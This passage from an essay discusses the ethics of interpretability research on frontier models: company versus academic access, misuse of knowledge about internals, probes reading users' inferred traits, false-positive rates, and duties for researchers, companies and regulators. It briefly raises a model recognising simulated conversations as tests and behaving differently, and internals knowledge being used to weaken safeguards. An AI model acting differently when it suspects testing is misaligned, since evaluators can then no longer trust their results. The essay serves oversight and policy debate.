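The companies can reply that, without their work, there would be almost no evidence about the internals of the most capable models. Only a developer can examine such a model before release, and few universities could pay for the computing. Company researchers helped extend sparse autoencoders from small models to models with billions of parameters, and the work on a "global workspace" in Claude needed access that only Anthropic could give.

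This is a good argument for company research, but it doesn't justify leaving the checking to companies as well. Many of the ideas came from outside these companies. University researchers developed much of the work on probes, and Wang and colleagues could find the name-completion circuit because anyone can download GPT-2 small. Lan and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as needing relatively few resources and not relying heavily on closed institutions. That is true of research on small open models, but the models in system cards are mostly closed.

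### Misuse and the privacy of users

Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards. This gives companies a legitimate reason to keep some findings secret, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a result because it is dangerous or embarrassing.

User privacy is a separate problem. A language model can often respond better if it infers something about the person it is talking to. If someone asks which painkillers are safe in the first three months of pregnancy, the model may infer that she is pregnant without ever mentioning it, and a probe might then read this from the activations. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question what models represent about their users. As with any probe, success would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

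If the model uses an inferred trait, it may treat people differently without their knowledge, for example by giving a simpler answer to someone whose spelling suggests little education. Reading the trait from the model can do harm even if the model doesn't use it. A company that stored the result would have a record of something the user never chose to disclose, and the user couldn't correct the record without knowing it existed.

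The record would often be wrong. Suppose 1% of users have a certain illness, and a probe is right for 90% of people with the illness and 90% of people without it. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 90 who are ill and 990 who aren't, so only about one flagged user in 12 would have the illness.

Nothing in the September card suggests that Anthropic reads personal traits in this way. But the company already runs a probe on all of Fable 5.1's traffic to look for cyberattacks, so reading activations at scale is practical.

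### What authors, companies and regulators should do

Researchers who write about a model's internals for a release decision should say which version of the model they examined, how they chose the transcripts and how often their method is wrong. They should also decide, before examining the model, which findings would lead them to advise against release. Those who work for the developer should say so, and state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

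Companies should repeat the analysis on the final model and include ordinary transcripts chosen at random. They should report every attempt at a test, including failures, and let outsiders examine activations as well as outputs. If they read users' traits at all, they should have a specific reason, tell users and delete the results quickly.

Regulators are better placed than companies to decide how large a risk the public should bear. They could also check a company's test by having another organisation supply a mix of safe and unsafe models without telling the company which are which. This would give an independent estimate of how many unsafe models pass, though it would miss flaws that nobody knows how to create on purpose. Accepting a reassuring analysis of a model's internals in place of behavioural tests would be a mistake, since outsiders testing behaviour caught the incidents that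 led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk.

Some of these duties conflict. Giving outsiders access to a model's internals makes it more likely that someone will steal the weights or misuse what they learn. Evaluators could work on the company's own computers to reduce this risk, but the company could then see what they were looking for. A researcher may also have a duty to tell the public about a finding that their employment contract requires them to keep confidential. A regulator could help by giving researchers a protected way to report such findings without publishing them.

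The conflict between privacy and safety is harder to avoid. Real conversations provide the best evidence of how a model treats people when it isn't being tested, but examining its activations during them may expose what it has inferred about the users. Simulated conversations avoid this, but the model may recognise them as tests. Users could volunteer their conversations, but volunteers may differ from other users, and the model might behave differently if it could tell that they had volunteered.
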